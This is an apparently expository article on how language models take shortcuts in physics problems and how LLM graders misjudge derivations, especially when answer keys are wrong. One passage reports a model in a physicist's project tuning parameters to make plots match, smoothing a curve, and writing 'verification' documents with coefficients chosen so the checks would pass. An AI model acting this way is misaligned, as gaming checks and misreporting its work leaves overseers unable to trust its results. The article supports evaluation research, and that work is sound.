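Whether quoting a formula is a shortcut depends on what the problem asks for. Quoting T = 2π√(L/g) to find the length of a pendulum with a period of 2 s is fine, because the formula is a standard result. If the problem asks for a derivation of that formula, quoting it skips the whole task.

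This makes the label partly a judgement about what the problem's author wanted, and benchmarks rarely record that. Ren and colleagues advise against using the label in subjects where recall is the expected method.

### The shape of an elastic rope

Their clearest physics example is an elastic rope of zero natural length. The model recalled the rope's parabolic shape instead of deriving it, citing "time constraints", although the derivation is short.

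The rope has mass M and stiffness K, and its ends are at the same height, a distance w apart. For each point on the rope, s is the fraction of the rope's mass between that point and the middle, counted as negative on the left, so the ends are at s = −½ and s = ½.

1. With zero natural length, a piece of rope pulls with a force proportional to its length. A piece containing a small fraction ds of the mass has stiffness K/ds, so the tension has a horizontal part K dx/ds and a vertical part K dy/ds.
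2. Gravity has no horizontal part, so K dx/ds is the same everywhere. The horizontal position is therefore linear in s, and the positions of the ends give x = ws.
3. The vertical part of the tension has to grow by the weight of each piece, so K d²y/ds² = Mg. Measured from the lowest point, the height is quadratic in s, y = Mgs²/(2K).
4. Substituting s = x/w gives y = Mgx²/(2Kw²), which is a parabola.

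*Some Static Properties of Slinky* (Eskandari-asl, 2018) derives the same formula for a Slinky, a toy spring whose natural length is negligible, by treating it as a row of small masses joined by shorter springs. The horizontal gaps between neighbouring masses are all equal, while the vertical gaps grow by the same amount from one mass to the next.

An ordinary chain hangs differently because it cannot stretch. The weight between two of its points is proportional to the length of chain between them, so the chain forms a catenary. The steeper parts of the elastic rope stretch more and become thinner, so the weight between two points is proportional to their horizontal distance.

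A non-zero natural length would expose the recall, but new values of M, K or w would not, since the curve is a parabola for all of them. In *Exact shape of an ideal heavy spring suspended at both ends*, Belardinelli (2025) finds that the curve is a parabola only in the limit of a very soft spring and a catenary only in the limit of a very stiff one.

For example, suppose the rope's natural length is 1 m, a pull equal to its own weight stretches it by 1 m, and its ends are 1 m apart. The middle then hangs 43 cm below the ends, whereas the formula for zero natural length gives 12.5 cm. The rope also doesn't form a parabola. Horizontally halfway from the lowest point to one end, it has risen 23% of the way up, while a parabola would have risen 25%, a difference large enough to fail a 5% tolerance.

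| Question | Correct answer | Is "it is a parabola" enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape for another mass, stiffness or span | A parabola | Yes |
| Effect on the depth of moving the ends twice as far apart | None, it stays Mg/(8K) | No |
| Shape for the rope with a natural length of 1 m | Neither a parabola nor a catenary | No, it is false |

The natural length is still zero in the second question, so the remembered fact is still true but isn't enough to answer the question. Eskandari-asl suggests it as a classroom demonstration: someone holds a Slinky by both ends and moves their hands apart. Most people expect the depth of the sag to shrink, as it does for ordinary string.

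Neither change rules out recall. Belardinelli's formula is published, so a model could recall it too. The changed question makes recall less likely because fewer texts contain the result.

### Why checking the steps is a poor test

A grader looking for the first false step might find none in the rope solution, because the recalled shape is correct. The missing derivation would be easier to catch if the trace contained "As derived above, the shape is a parabola," which would be a false claim about the trace, instead of "I recall that the shape is a parabola."

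Ren and colleagues tested a model that checks steps without considering the overall strategy. They gave it 226 solutions with correct answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry, of which 109 were shortcuts and 117 were clean. The checker reported an error in 85% of the shortcuts but also in 53% of the clean solutions, so its reports were weak evidence of a shortcut.

These figures also suggest that recall without a false statement may be less common than recall with one. The checker flagged something in most of the shortcuts, although many of the flags may have been mistaken or about unrelated slips. The results do not separate physics from the other subjects.

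### Changing the numbers

A common way to test for memorized answers is to keep a problem's wording and change its numbers. *ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 physics problems and 15 models. A program generated three variants of each problem with the same physics, and the check accepted answers within 1% of the reference.

On average, the models solved about 70% of the original problems and 47% of the changed ones, a drop of 22.5 percentage points. A model got credit for a changed problem only if it solved every variant. The paper attributes the drop to memorization and superficial pattern matching, but this scoring rule lowers scores by itself. A model that had memorized nothing and had an independent 70% chance of solving each of three variants would solve all three only 34% of the time.

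A model's chances of solving different variants of the same problem are not really independent, so the all-or-nothing scoring rule probably doesn't account for the fall in quite this way, though it could still explain much of it. Comparing the average score on single variants with the score on the originals would have been a fairer test, but the published results give only the all-or-nothing score. The models are also old by now. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest tested.

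A larger limitation is that changing a problem's numbers detects only remembered numerical answers, not remembered formulas. Most of the physics shortcuts that Ren and colleagues found involve formulas, so a model could pass every variant in a test like ABench-Physics without deriving anything.

### Formulas stated without a derivation

Marking schemes that give points for intermediate steps can detect some of these cases. In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues, 2025), a physics student graded 600 solutions to six mechanics problems with the official schemes of the German Physics Olympiad, and a physics teacher independently graded 60 of them. The solutions came from two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. In three of the six problems, both models often stated formulas without the necessary derivation.

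On a problem about a helicopter on Mars, all 20 solutions by o1-preview scored 9 out of 10. The point that models most often lost was for relating the rotor to the mass of gas it pushes down each second. A rotor of area A that pushes gas of density ρ down at speed v moves a mass ρAv each second. It therefore gives the gas momentum at a rate of ρAv², which equals the upward force. Since v is proportional to the rotor's frequency f, the force is proportional to ρf². The models assumed this proportionality, which is correct, instead of deriving it.

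In a problem about rockets and satellites, o1-preview often wrote down the correct final formula with no explanation. It sometimes wrote that the formula follows from integrating the equation for radial motion under gravity, but it always left out the integration, which is the difficult part.

The third case involved the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's frequency when its source or receiver moves. Some of the lowest-scoring solutions had the correct final result but used an accurate approximation for two successive Doppler shifts at low speed without deriving it. A final-answer check would have given them full marks.

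In a simplified version, a stationary animal emits a sound of frequency f, which reflects off an insect flying towards it at speed v. The echo has frequency f(c + v)/(c − v), where c is the speed of sound, or roughly f(1 + 2v/c) at low speed. The approximate frequency shift is too small by a fraction v/c. At 10 m/s this error is 3%, within a 5% tolerance, but at a tenth of the speed of sound it is 10%, and the answer would be marked wrong. A faster target would therefore expose a solver who had only the approximation.

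When Tschisgale and colleagues asked o1-preview where its approximation came from, it gave a clear and correct derivation that would have earned full credit. A missing derivation therefore doesn't show that the model can't produce one. It may only reflect a different standard for what a solution can take for granted, which the prompt's request for a detailed explanation evidently didn't settle. Either way, a student reading the solution doesn't see how the approximation is derived.

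A model can recall a result even if the problem was not in its training data. The Doppler problem was one of two in the set whose solutions were not public before the models' training data ended, but the approximation is widely known.

### How often physicists and model judges found shortcuts

Ren and colleagues first had a language model sort solutions into suspected shortcuts and clean ones. They then gave 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to experts with PhDs in the subject, who did not see how the first model had sorted them. One expert labelled each solution and later reviewed the label. The researchers included many suspected shortcuts, 107 of the 300, so that the experts would have enough positive cases to study.

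For larger counts, a panel of the same three models decided by majority vote. No model judged its own solutions, so for those the other two had to agree. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. The resulting physics figures measure quite different things.

| Figure | What it is a share of | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 26.5% | Physics solutions in the enriched sample | Experts |
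| 2.0% | Solutions to easy textbook problems | Panel |
| 15.9% | Solutions to competition problems | Panel |
| 26.9% | Solutions to physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | Panel |
| 65.5% | Physics shortcuts, counting those with a guessed formula | Panel |
| 5.2% | Correct physics answers by the three models above | Panel |

The definition of a shortcut requires a correct answer, but the first five figures also count shortcuts with wrong answers. Only the last figure is restricted to solutions that a final-answer check would accept.

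Because of the enrichment, the 26.5% does not estimate how common shortcuts are. The first judge flagged about 13% of the three models' physics solutions overall. In the labelled sample, experts confirmed 54% of its physics flags and found shortcuts in 17% of the solutions it had passed. Ren and colleagues combined these figures into a corrected estimate of 0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87%, or about 22%. Most of that total comes from solutions the judge passed, and the 17% rate for those rests on only 12 solutions.

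The panel also misses many shortcuts. Its published physics rates correspond to 98 usable expert labels, 26 of them shortcuts. The panel missed 11 of the 26 and wrongly flagged 7 clean solutions. In the physics shortcuts that the first judge missed, the model typically stated the decisive formula as known or cited an equation from a paper instead of deriving it. To recognize this, the judge may have to work through the physics, for instance by checking whether a law's conditions hold.

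The rise from 2.0% to 26.9% probably reflects difficulty in part, but the harder sets also included weaker models such as GPT-4.1, whose physics solutions the panel flagged 43% of the time. The rise persists when the comparison includes only the strongest version from each developer, though Ren and colleagues report that check only for the three subjects together.

Newer models do not always take fewer shortcuts. The panel flagged shortcuts in 7% of the physics solutions by Claude Opus 4.7 and 24% of those by its successor, Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 had the lowest rate, at 5%.

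In 91 of the 139 flagged physics solutions (65.5%), the model recalled a formula, chose one that seemed plausible, or guessed its form from the units, and then at most checked or fitted its constants. Numerical search, trying candidates one by one, and extrapolating from a few cases together made up only 4% of physics shortcuts, compared with 25% in mathematics. One likely reason is that the result of a physics derivation is seldom easy to check. A proposed force law, for example, usually has no test as simple as the division that checks a proposed prime factor.

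The categories assigned to shortcuts are less reliable than the flags that identify them. Among 67 solutions that both the first judge and an expert considered shortcuts, the two chose the same category only 48% of the time. Most physics shortcuts plausibly involve a guessed formula, but this disagreement makes the exact share uncertain.

### Why so few correct answers were shortcuts

The 5.2% comes from the three panel models' solutions to competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam. The published percentages match the following counts.

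| Panel's verdict | Correct answer | No correct answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Clean | 92 | 218 | 310 |
| Total | 97 | 248 | 345 |

Shortcuts made up 10% of all the solutions but only 5% of the correct ones (5 of 97). They led to a correct answer 14% of the time, compared with 30% for clean solutions. Ren and colleagues explain that guessed physics formulas are usually wrong.

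A formula is hard to guess because every factor, exponent and sign has to be right. The 5.2% figure therefore depends on the questions as well as the models, and it would probably be higher on questions that ask only whether a quantity rises or falls.

The 5.2% estimate also rests on only five solutions, so sampling error alone allows a true share of roughly 2% to 12%. Correcting for the shortcuts that the panel missed would raise the estimate. In the labelled sample, 11 of the 76 physics solutions that the panel passed were shortcuts. At the same rate, about 45 of the 310 solutions it passed here would be shortcuts. If those were correct as rarely as the flagged ones, shortcuts would make up about 12% of correct answers. If they were correct as often as the other solutions, the share would be about 19%. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that 5.2% is a low estimate.

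Faulty reference answers add more uncertainty. Experts working with Ren and colleagues judged about 3% of the problems sampled across the three subjects to be defective. Ansari and colleagues found far more defects among the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They also examined 56 questions from PHYBench, which both studies also drew on, where the benchmark had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. Only three of the rejections were due to the model's errors. Most were due to errors in PHYBench's own grading program, which Ren and colleagues did not use.

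Some of the 30 apparently unsuccessful shortcuts may therefore have been correct. But so may some of the 218 clean solutions, so the share could rise or fall.

The figure may also not apply to stronger models, which probably recall more formulas correctly. Across all three subjects, Claude Opus 4.7's shortcuts were correct more often than its clean solutions, while GPT-4.1's shortcuts were correct only 7% of the time.

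### Telling the model not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also tested whether instructions could prevent shortcuts. They wrote four prompts, each of which allowed the model to say that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The results below cover the same 345 combinations of problem and model and are again converted from percentages.

| Prompt | Correct | Shortcuts | Correct and clean | Declined to answer |
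|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97 | 35 | 92 | 0 |
| Lists the forbidden shortcuts | 81 | 21 | 77 | 21 |
| Requires proof that no other answer is possible | 83 | 15 | 82 | 33 |
| Explains the grading rule and allows justified searches | 84 | 22 | 79 | 21 |
| Requires a plan and marks each key step as derived or guessed | 73 | 15 | 72 | 33 |

Every prompt reduced shortcuts, but also reduced correct and clean solutions. With the strictest prompt (last row), correct answers fell by 24. Only four of the lost answers were shortcuts, and the other 20 were solutions of the kind the panel had accepted. In mathematics, by contrast, the same prompt reduced the score by 8.8 percentage points but the share of correct and clean solutions by only 1.2 points.

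Ren and colleagues conclude that in physics the strict prompt made models decline problems they could have solved, which probably explains some of the lost solutions. Others may have been shortcuts that the panel had missed, in which case the prompt worked better than it seems. The counts are consistent with either explanation. The prompt that required proof of a unique answer looks like the best compromise, since it reduced shortcuts as much as the strict prompt did and kept ten more correct and clean solutions.

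It is less clear why models take shortcuts. Ren and colleagues suspect a common training method that rewards a model only when its final answer matches the reference, though they did not test this. Under that method, a model can earn a reward by guessing but never by admitting failure.

### Fitting an answer to what is already known

A model can also start from a plausible formula and choose its constants to match known results. Suppose a ball weighing 1 N falls through air at a steady 10 m/s, and a model writes drag as proportional to speed. At a steady speed the drag equals the weight, so the constant must be 0.1 N per m/s. The formula then reproduces the 10 m/s only because the model used that speed to choose the constant.

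Drag on a ball in air is more nearly proportional to the square of its speed. A second ball of the same size that weighs 4 N would fall at about 20 m/s, but the fitted formula gives 40 m/s. Asking about the second ball therefore reveals the false law, which asking about the first cannot do.

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, encountered more elaborate versions of this in a research project. Over two weeks in December 2025, he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force, using only text prompts. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. The usual approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the aim was to fix the prediction there.

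After three days the model had produced a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots. Schwartz then read it closely and found that the model had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. A later plot was supposed to show the uncertainty from three sources, but the model left out the variations from one source as too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother.

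The correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the earlier one. Someone comparing only the pictures would have had little reason to reject the earlier plot, even though its uncertainty band didn't represent the uncertainty.

The model sometimes fitted its checks as well. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas reduced to known results in a simpler approximation, it produced "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper, which it had chosen to make the required condition hold. In another case, its code calculated the full prediction by multiplying a simpler result by a correction factor. When the factor was 1, the code returned the simpler result, but it would have done so whether or not that result was correct.

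The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. The model had taken the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. This resembles the case in which GPT-5.6-Sol borrowed a minus sign from a paper about a related quantity, except that here every later result depended on the borrowed formula. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. He then corrected it with one prompt, telling the model that the part describing particles moving along with the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new one from first principles.

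The project shows how agreement with an expected result can conceal a missing derivation. It is not strictly an example of flawed reasoning behind a correct answer, because it was not a benchmark problem with a reference answer and the borrowed formula was wrong. It is one physicist's account of one project with a model that newer ones have since surpassed, and it does not estimate how often this happens.

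Standard tests in the field exposed many of the remaining errors. One checked whether the prediction stayed the same when an arbitrary energy scale in the calculation changed, and another checked whether it agreed with simpler calculations where those are reliable. Such tests work like the second ball, as long as nobody adjusts the formula to pass them. Schwartz had to tell the model which tests to run, but it then finished each one in about five minutes.

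Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check detailed versions of the calculations. Agreement among all three models was usually a good sign, but in a few places all of them missed the same terms. None could correctly apply a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π) in the result.

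## What happens when graders read the steps

Reading the derivation can catch flaws that a final-answer check misses, but physicists can rarely read thousands of traces, so the grader is usually another language model. Schwartz's cross-checks, in which three models sometimes missed the same terms, suggest that such graders have blind spots. Controlled experiments show that they also rely heavily on the reference answer, which helps least when a solution reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

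### Eight graders and one answer key

Yeadon and colleagues gave their 237 labelled traces to eight language models and asked each one whether the trace contained a false step and, if so, which step came first. The graders ranged from fairly small open models, such as Qwen3-32B, to Claude Fable 5. Each grader saw every trace under several conditions:

- with no reference answer
- with the reference answer, described as unverified and possibly wrong
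- with the reference answer, certified as correct

The prompt for the certified condition also warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain an earlier false step.

Simply counting the errors that a grader finds would reward one that objects to everything. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught 97% of the flawed traces without the answer, but it also flagged 92% of the sound ones. The study therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

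balanced accuracy = ½ (share of flawed traces flagged + share of sound traces passed).

A grader that flags every trace, flags none, or guesses at random scores 0.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.525. Fable 5, the best of the eight graders, flagged 73% of the flawed traces and passed 96% of the sound ones, for a score of 0.844.

The graders' average balanced accuracy was 0.637 without the answer, 0.712 with the unverified answer, and 0.796 with the certified one. Most of this improvement came from traces with wrong answers, so it overstates how much better the graders became at checking physics.

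| Average over eight graders | No answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Wrong-answer traces flagged | about 65% | about 95% |
| Flawed correct traces flagged | about 52% | about 44% |
| Sound traces flagged by mistake | 34.5% | 24.3% |
| Flawed traces with the first false step named exactly | 26% | 38% |

When graders were given the certified answer, their recall on wrong-answer traces, meaning the share they flagged, rose by 0.299. On the 24 flawed traces with correct answers, recall fell by 0.083 (95% interval for the change: −0.196 to +0.030). Because the interval includes zero, the experiment doesn't establish that the certified answer made graders worse at finding these errors, but it gives no evidence that the answer helped. Recall on these traces fell for six graders, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for one.

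A program that checks only the final answer can score well without examining any steps. It catches all 83 traces with wrong answers but none of the 24 flawed traces with correct answers, for a detection rate of 77.6% among flawed traces. It also passes all 130 sound traces. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888, higher than the average grader's score even when graders have the certified answer.

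That score depends on the mix of traces. If the models had produced only 10 wrong answers and the same 24 flawed traces with correct answers, the rule would catch 10 of 34 flawed traces and score about 0.65. With no wrong answers, it would score 0.5. Comparing answers becomes a worse substitute for checking the reasoning as models answer more questions correctly.

When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at traces with correct answers, balanced accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.586 to 0.597. Graders who had the certified answer were more willing to pass any trace that matched it, so they wrongly flagged fewer sound traces but missed more flawed ones.

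Some of that leniency is reasonable, because false steps are much rarer in traces with correct answers. However, the improved overall score is not evidence that the grader now checks derivations better.

False alarms also matter to a teacher or researcher looking for correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. With the certified answer, the average grader would flag about 10 of the 24 flawed traces with correct answers and about 32 of the 130 sound ones. Only about a quarter of the traces it flagged would be flawed, compared with 16% if it chose traces at random. Without the answer, Fable 5 flagged far fewer sound traces, about five, but judging by the published counts, it caught no more than half of the flawed ones.

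### Which errors the graders found

The graders' success also depended on how the false step related to the answer.

| Role of the false step | Traces | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired or exploratory | 8 | 45% | 36% |
| Supplementary claim | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| Numerical or algebraic, answer unchanged | 7 | 57% | 55% |
| Load-bearing | 2 | 88% | 56% |

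None of the four groups improved. The last row is the most worrying but also the weakest evidence, because it covers only two traces, the eigenvalue count and the violin mute. Eight graders gave 16 verdicts on them in each condition, with 14 flags without the answer and nine with it. Errors that the answer depends on may well be easier to spot than stray remarks, but two traces are too few to establish that.

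Some apparent misses may also be disputes about the labels, especially for the repaired and exploratory errors.

These figures count a flag even if the grader blames the wrong step. Graders identified the first false step in only 26% of flawed traces when they didn't have the certified answer and 38% when they did. Having the answer cut the share of flawed traces they missed from 38% to 17%, but raised the share in which they blamed a later step from 21% to 35%. This would happen if graders worked backwards from the wrong conclusion and stopped at the first step that looked suspicious. Yeadon and colleagues consider that explanation consistent with the data but did not test it.

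Graders found the exact faulty step most often, 42% of the time, when they gave a verdict first and saw the answer afterwards, but this did not remove the imbalance. After seeing the answer, they flagged 94% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18% of the flawed correct ones. They also withdrew some correct objections. Compared with a control in which graders only reconsidered, revealing the answer led them to withdraw an extra 41% of their flags on sound traces and an extra 19% of their flags on flawed correct traces.

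Showing the trace one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, did not help either. Balanced accuracy was 0.614, and graders identified the exact step with the error in only 20% of flawed traces. One reason is that every step gives the grader another chance to raise a false alarm. With a 5% chance per step, a sound ten-step trace would draw at least one false objection about 40% of the time. Hiding the later steps also removes context, so the result doesn't show whether the step-by-step grading or the missing context hurt performance.

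### Swapping the answer key

The comparisons so far involve different traces, and wrong-answer traces might contain more obvious errors. To isolate the effect of the answer key, Yeadon and colleagues kept each trace fixed and changed only the answer labeled correct in the prompt. They left out Kimi K3, whose interface doesn't let users turn off the randomness in its output, leaving seven graders.

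The shell that breaks in two can illustrate both versions of the swap. If one piece flies up and the other down, each at speed w with w² = 2gH, the correct average landing distance is 1.41uT, but a careless centre-of-mass argument gives uT.

| Trace | Certified answer | What a grader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Careless argument, ends in uT | 1.41uT (true key) | Flag it |
| Careless argument, ends in uT | uT (false key) | Flag it |
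| Sound argument, ends in 1.41uT | 1.41uT (true key) | Pass it |
| Sound argument, ends in 1.41uT | uT (false key) | Pass it |

The first two rows show the same derivation with the same error. In the real experiment, on 82 wrong-answer traces, replacing the true key with the trace's own wrong answer cut the flagging rate by 65.9 percentage points. With this false key, graders flagged the traces 39 points less often than with no key.

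The false key also led graders to pass traces whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a grader without the answer had identified the exact step containing the error. Graders then passed the trace in only two of those cases when given the true key, but in 98 when given the false one. Evidently, a matching answer was enough to make them accept a derivation even when they were able to find its error.

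For the reverse swap, Yeadon and colleagues took 50 sound traces and certified to graders, as the correct answer, a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580. In 165 of the 199 new flags (83%), the grader faulted a step before the conclusion. In the shell example, this would be like objecting to a correct calculation of the fall time because the final distance did not match the key. Someone who read only the grader's explanation could easily mistake it for a valid objection to the physics.

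Stronger graders were no more resistant to a false answer key. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer traces without a key and 19% with the false one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%. With the false key, both flagged a smaller share than any other grader did without a key. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash still flagged most traces, but it flags nearly everything, so this is weak evidence that it judged independently of the key.

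The first swap is stronger evidence than the result for traces with flawed reasoning but correct answers, because it uses more traces and depends mainly on whether their final answers are wrong, which the labellers rarely disputed. The reverse swap depends a little more on the labels, since some of the 50 sound traces could contain errors that everyone missed. But missed errors could hardly explain a 58-point increase when only the answer key changed.

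### Wrong keys in real benchmarks

False answer keys are a practical problem in benchmarks. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a defective key.

In a broader audit by Ansari and colleagues, physicists attributed each of 308 apparent failures to the benchmark, the automatic grader or the model. They counted wrong reference answers, inconsistent or ambiguous wording, and missing assumptions as benchmark errors. The audit covered several benchmarks already described, as well as CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory, and a set of doctoral qualifying exam problems assembled in *PRISM-PHYSICS* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

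| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | Not available | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Not available | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Benchmark errors thus account for 63% of the cases and model errors for 6%. These figures don't generalize to all physics questions, because for the first four benchmarks the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, which concentrates faulty questions in the sample. The other two benchmarks better indicate how common defects are, because the physicists reviewed questions regardless of how the model had done. They found defects in 30 of 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and 21 of 56 CritPt questions.

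The selection also excluded wrong answers that matched a wrong key from the audit of the first four benchmarks, because the check had accepted them. The matching false key imitates these cases. Such cases are most likely where a question writer and a model share a habit, as with the textbook summary of critical damping. The audit therefore provides a lot of evidence about correct answers that benchmarks rejected, but much less about wrong answers that they accepted.

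One CritPt question has a defect that is easy to overlook. It asks for the ground-state energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a lattice of interacting quantum spins, and sets the interaction strength to 1. It doesn't specify whether this number multiplies products of Pauli matrices σ or of spin operators S = σ/2. Each product contains two operators, so the second convention makes every energy smaller by a factor of four. A grader with a key for one convention would reject a sound derivation in the other and, judging by the reverse swap, might well invent a false step to justify the rejection. The physicists fixed the question by writing out the formula for the energy.

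A sensible procedure is to have the grader read the derivation before it sees the answer key, and to treat any later disagreement as possible evidence against either the derivation or the key. Yeadon and colleagues recommend that evaluations always include a condition without the answer and report results separately for right and wrong answers. They also suggest changing only the key and grading the same derivation again as an easy test. If the verdict changes, the grader is relying on the key as well as the reasoning.

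### Marking physics scripts

Universities study model graders for a more practical reason, and their experiments also show that grading depends on the reference solution. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* compared five models with human markers on 1,151 questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, which were a useful mix of good and bad. The models marked the answers without a solution, with the official solution, and with a solution another model had deliberately altered, for instance by reversing a sign or doubling the main number.

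| Solution shown to the graders | Average marking error | Rank agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.849 |
| Correct | 0.083 | 0.885 |
| False | 0.316 | 0.772 |

Marking error is the difference between the five models' average mark and the human mark, as a fraction of the marks available. A single human marker's error against the majority was 0.051. Rank agreement is a correlation that equals 1 when two markers put all the answers in the same order. False solutions more than doubled the marking error compared with no solution, but the ranking changed fairly little. A department that looked only at rankings could therefore miss that many correct answers had lost their marks.

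Official solutions mostly helped with answers that looked right but weren't. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. With the official solutions, that number fell to two. One of the 13 was to a question about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool 28.0 m long, 8.5 m wide and 1.8 m deep. GPT-3.5 calculated the force from the weight of the water, about 4.2 × 10⁶ N, and left out the pressure of the air above it. The correct total is 2.8 × 10⁷ N, nearly seven times as large.

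Giving the graders written solutions did not stop them from rejecting correct answers. Without the solutions, nine answers that deserved full marks received a zero from all five models, and with them the number rose to 12. In one case, the question asked how much longer a 100 m football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The expected answer was 9.4 yards, and the models rejected 9.361. The graders seem to have used the written solution as a template, so they could mark down a correct answer for looking different.

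These results give little direct evidence about solutions that reach correct answers through flawed steps. Most of the questions carry only one or two marks, and nobody labelled false steps separately from the overall mark. A final-answer check would have caught the error in the pool problem. Longer derivations are the harder test. On 771 university exam questions, which typically carried three to six marks and came without solutions, the average error was 0.216.

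Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, gave model graders mark schemes that allot points to individual steps in mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum mechanics problems. In early trials, the graders were so unreliable without a scheme that the researchers dropped that condition. Newer models agreed with human markers better than older ones, which tended to give too many marks, but still had trouble awarding partial credit for flawed or incomplete reasoning.

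The human markers in that study gave no credit when a model forced a correct final value out of faulty steps, which is the right policy for catching fitted answers. However, they did not read every solution equally closely. In the first round, each model solved each problem three times. The markers graded the first solution in full and scanned the other two for key steps and results. If they noticed an error, they went back and marked all three in full. They could therefore have missed a false statement in the second or third solution if the key steps and results were all present.

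A mark scheme can penalize a missing derivation, as the German Olympiad scheme did, but it penalizes a false step only if that step carries a mark. For the rolling cylinder, the trace would earn full marks under a scheme with points for the energy equation, the moment of inertia and the speed, even though it opens by claiming that there is no friction. An extra point for explaining why friction does no work would expose the error, but the examiner would have to anticipate the misunderstanding.

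Donaldson and colleagues also found that when a grader saw all three solutions to a problem together, the first could set the standard for the others, and the grader sometimes overlooked errors in the middle of the long input. So they switched to marking one solution at a time. Comparing a sound derivation with a flawed one might reveal where they differ, but it could carry the same risks.

### Scoring a graph of formulas

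Zhao and colleagues remove the language model from the scoring itself. Their method turns each reference solution into a graph, with formulas as points and an arrow from each formula to those that depend on it. A program extracts the formulas from a trace and looks for matches in the graph. Each matched formula earns credit, and so do all the earlier formulas that lead to it. If F is the set of formulas in the graph and M the set of matches, the score is

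S = |M ∪ Anc(M)| / |F|,

where Anc(M) contains everything that the matched formulas depend on and the bars count formulas.

To compare two formulas, the program assigns random values between 2 and 20 to all but one of the variables, solves both formulas for the remaining variable, and checks that the solutions agree to about one part in a million. It repeats this at least ten times. The test readily detects a wrong sign or factor in an individual formula. But the program first substitutes any values given in the problem, so if the fall time is given as 1 s, gt/2 and gt²/2 would probably still match.

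The larger limitation comes from the credit given for earlier formulas. The example below uses a simple four-formula graph to show how the scoring would treat the gas-pressure derivation with two missing factors of 2.

| Formula in the reference graph | Formula in the flawed trace | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse per hit, 2mv | mv | Yes, because the force depends on it |
| Time between hits, 2L/v | L/v | Yes, because the force depends on it |
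| Force, F = mv²/L | F = mv²/L | Yes, it matches |
| Pressure, P = Nmv²/(AL) | P = Nmv²/(AL) | Yes, it matches |

The trace scores 4 out of 4 although half its formulas are false. The instructions for building the graphs require that a correct final answer receive full marks, and formulas that match nothing lose no marks. Zhao and colleagues chose this rule because a solver may skip steps or take another valid route, and requiring every formula to match would penalize good solutions. As a result, the method cannot detect errors in a trace that reaches the correct final answer, provided the program recognizes that answer.

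Grading with the graph is most useful when the final answer is wrong. A trace that has the correct impulse and time but multiplies them instead of dividing would get zero from a final-answer check and 2 out of 4 from the graph. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 29.4% on final answers and 54.1% on steps. On the hardest problems, it scored 22.0% and 50.3%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that final-answer scores alone severely understate what models can do, because a model may get much of the physics right before it fails.

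That conclusion is sound in principle, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Ansari and colleagues audited 74 rejected PRISM-Physics cases and found that none was the model's fault. In a separate evaluation, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 13.0% on 100 of the problems to 94.6% with a different grader on the 74 that remained after the physicists removed faulty ones. GPT-5 is an older model and surely made more real mistakes, but some of its solutions that seemed only partly correct were probably complete, with a final formula that the program did not recognize. Zhao and colleagues list notation that their program cannot parse and formulas that are equivalent only in the context of the problem.

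The scores had a rank correlation of 0.346 with those of human experts on 70 solutions by DeepSeek-V3. A language-model judge that marked each solution simply right or wrong had a correlation of 0.294. Both correlations are modest, and with 70 solutions the difference is too small to show which method is better.

Mistakes in the reference solution also carry over into the graph, and one sample printed in the paper has a faulty reference solution. In that sample, the electric field points away from the origin with strength E = Ae^(−br)/r, and the task is to find the charge density and then the total charge. The charge density is proportional to the divergence of the field, which the reference solution correctly calculates as Ae^(−br)/r² − Abe^(−br)/r. The solution then replaces this result with −Abe^(−br)/r² + 4πAδ(r), where δ(r) represents a point charge at the origin, but that is the divergence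 of a different field, Ae^(−br)/r².

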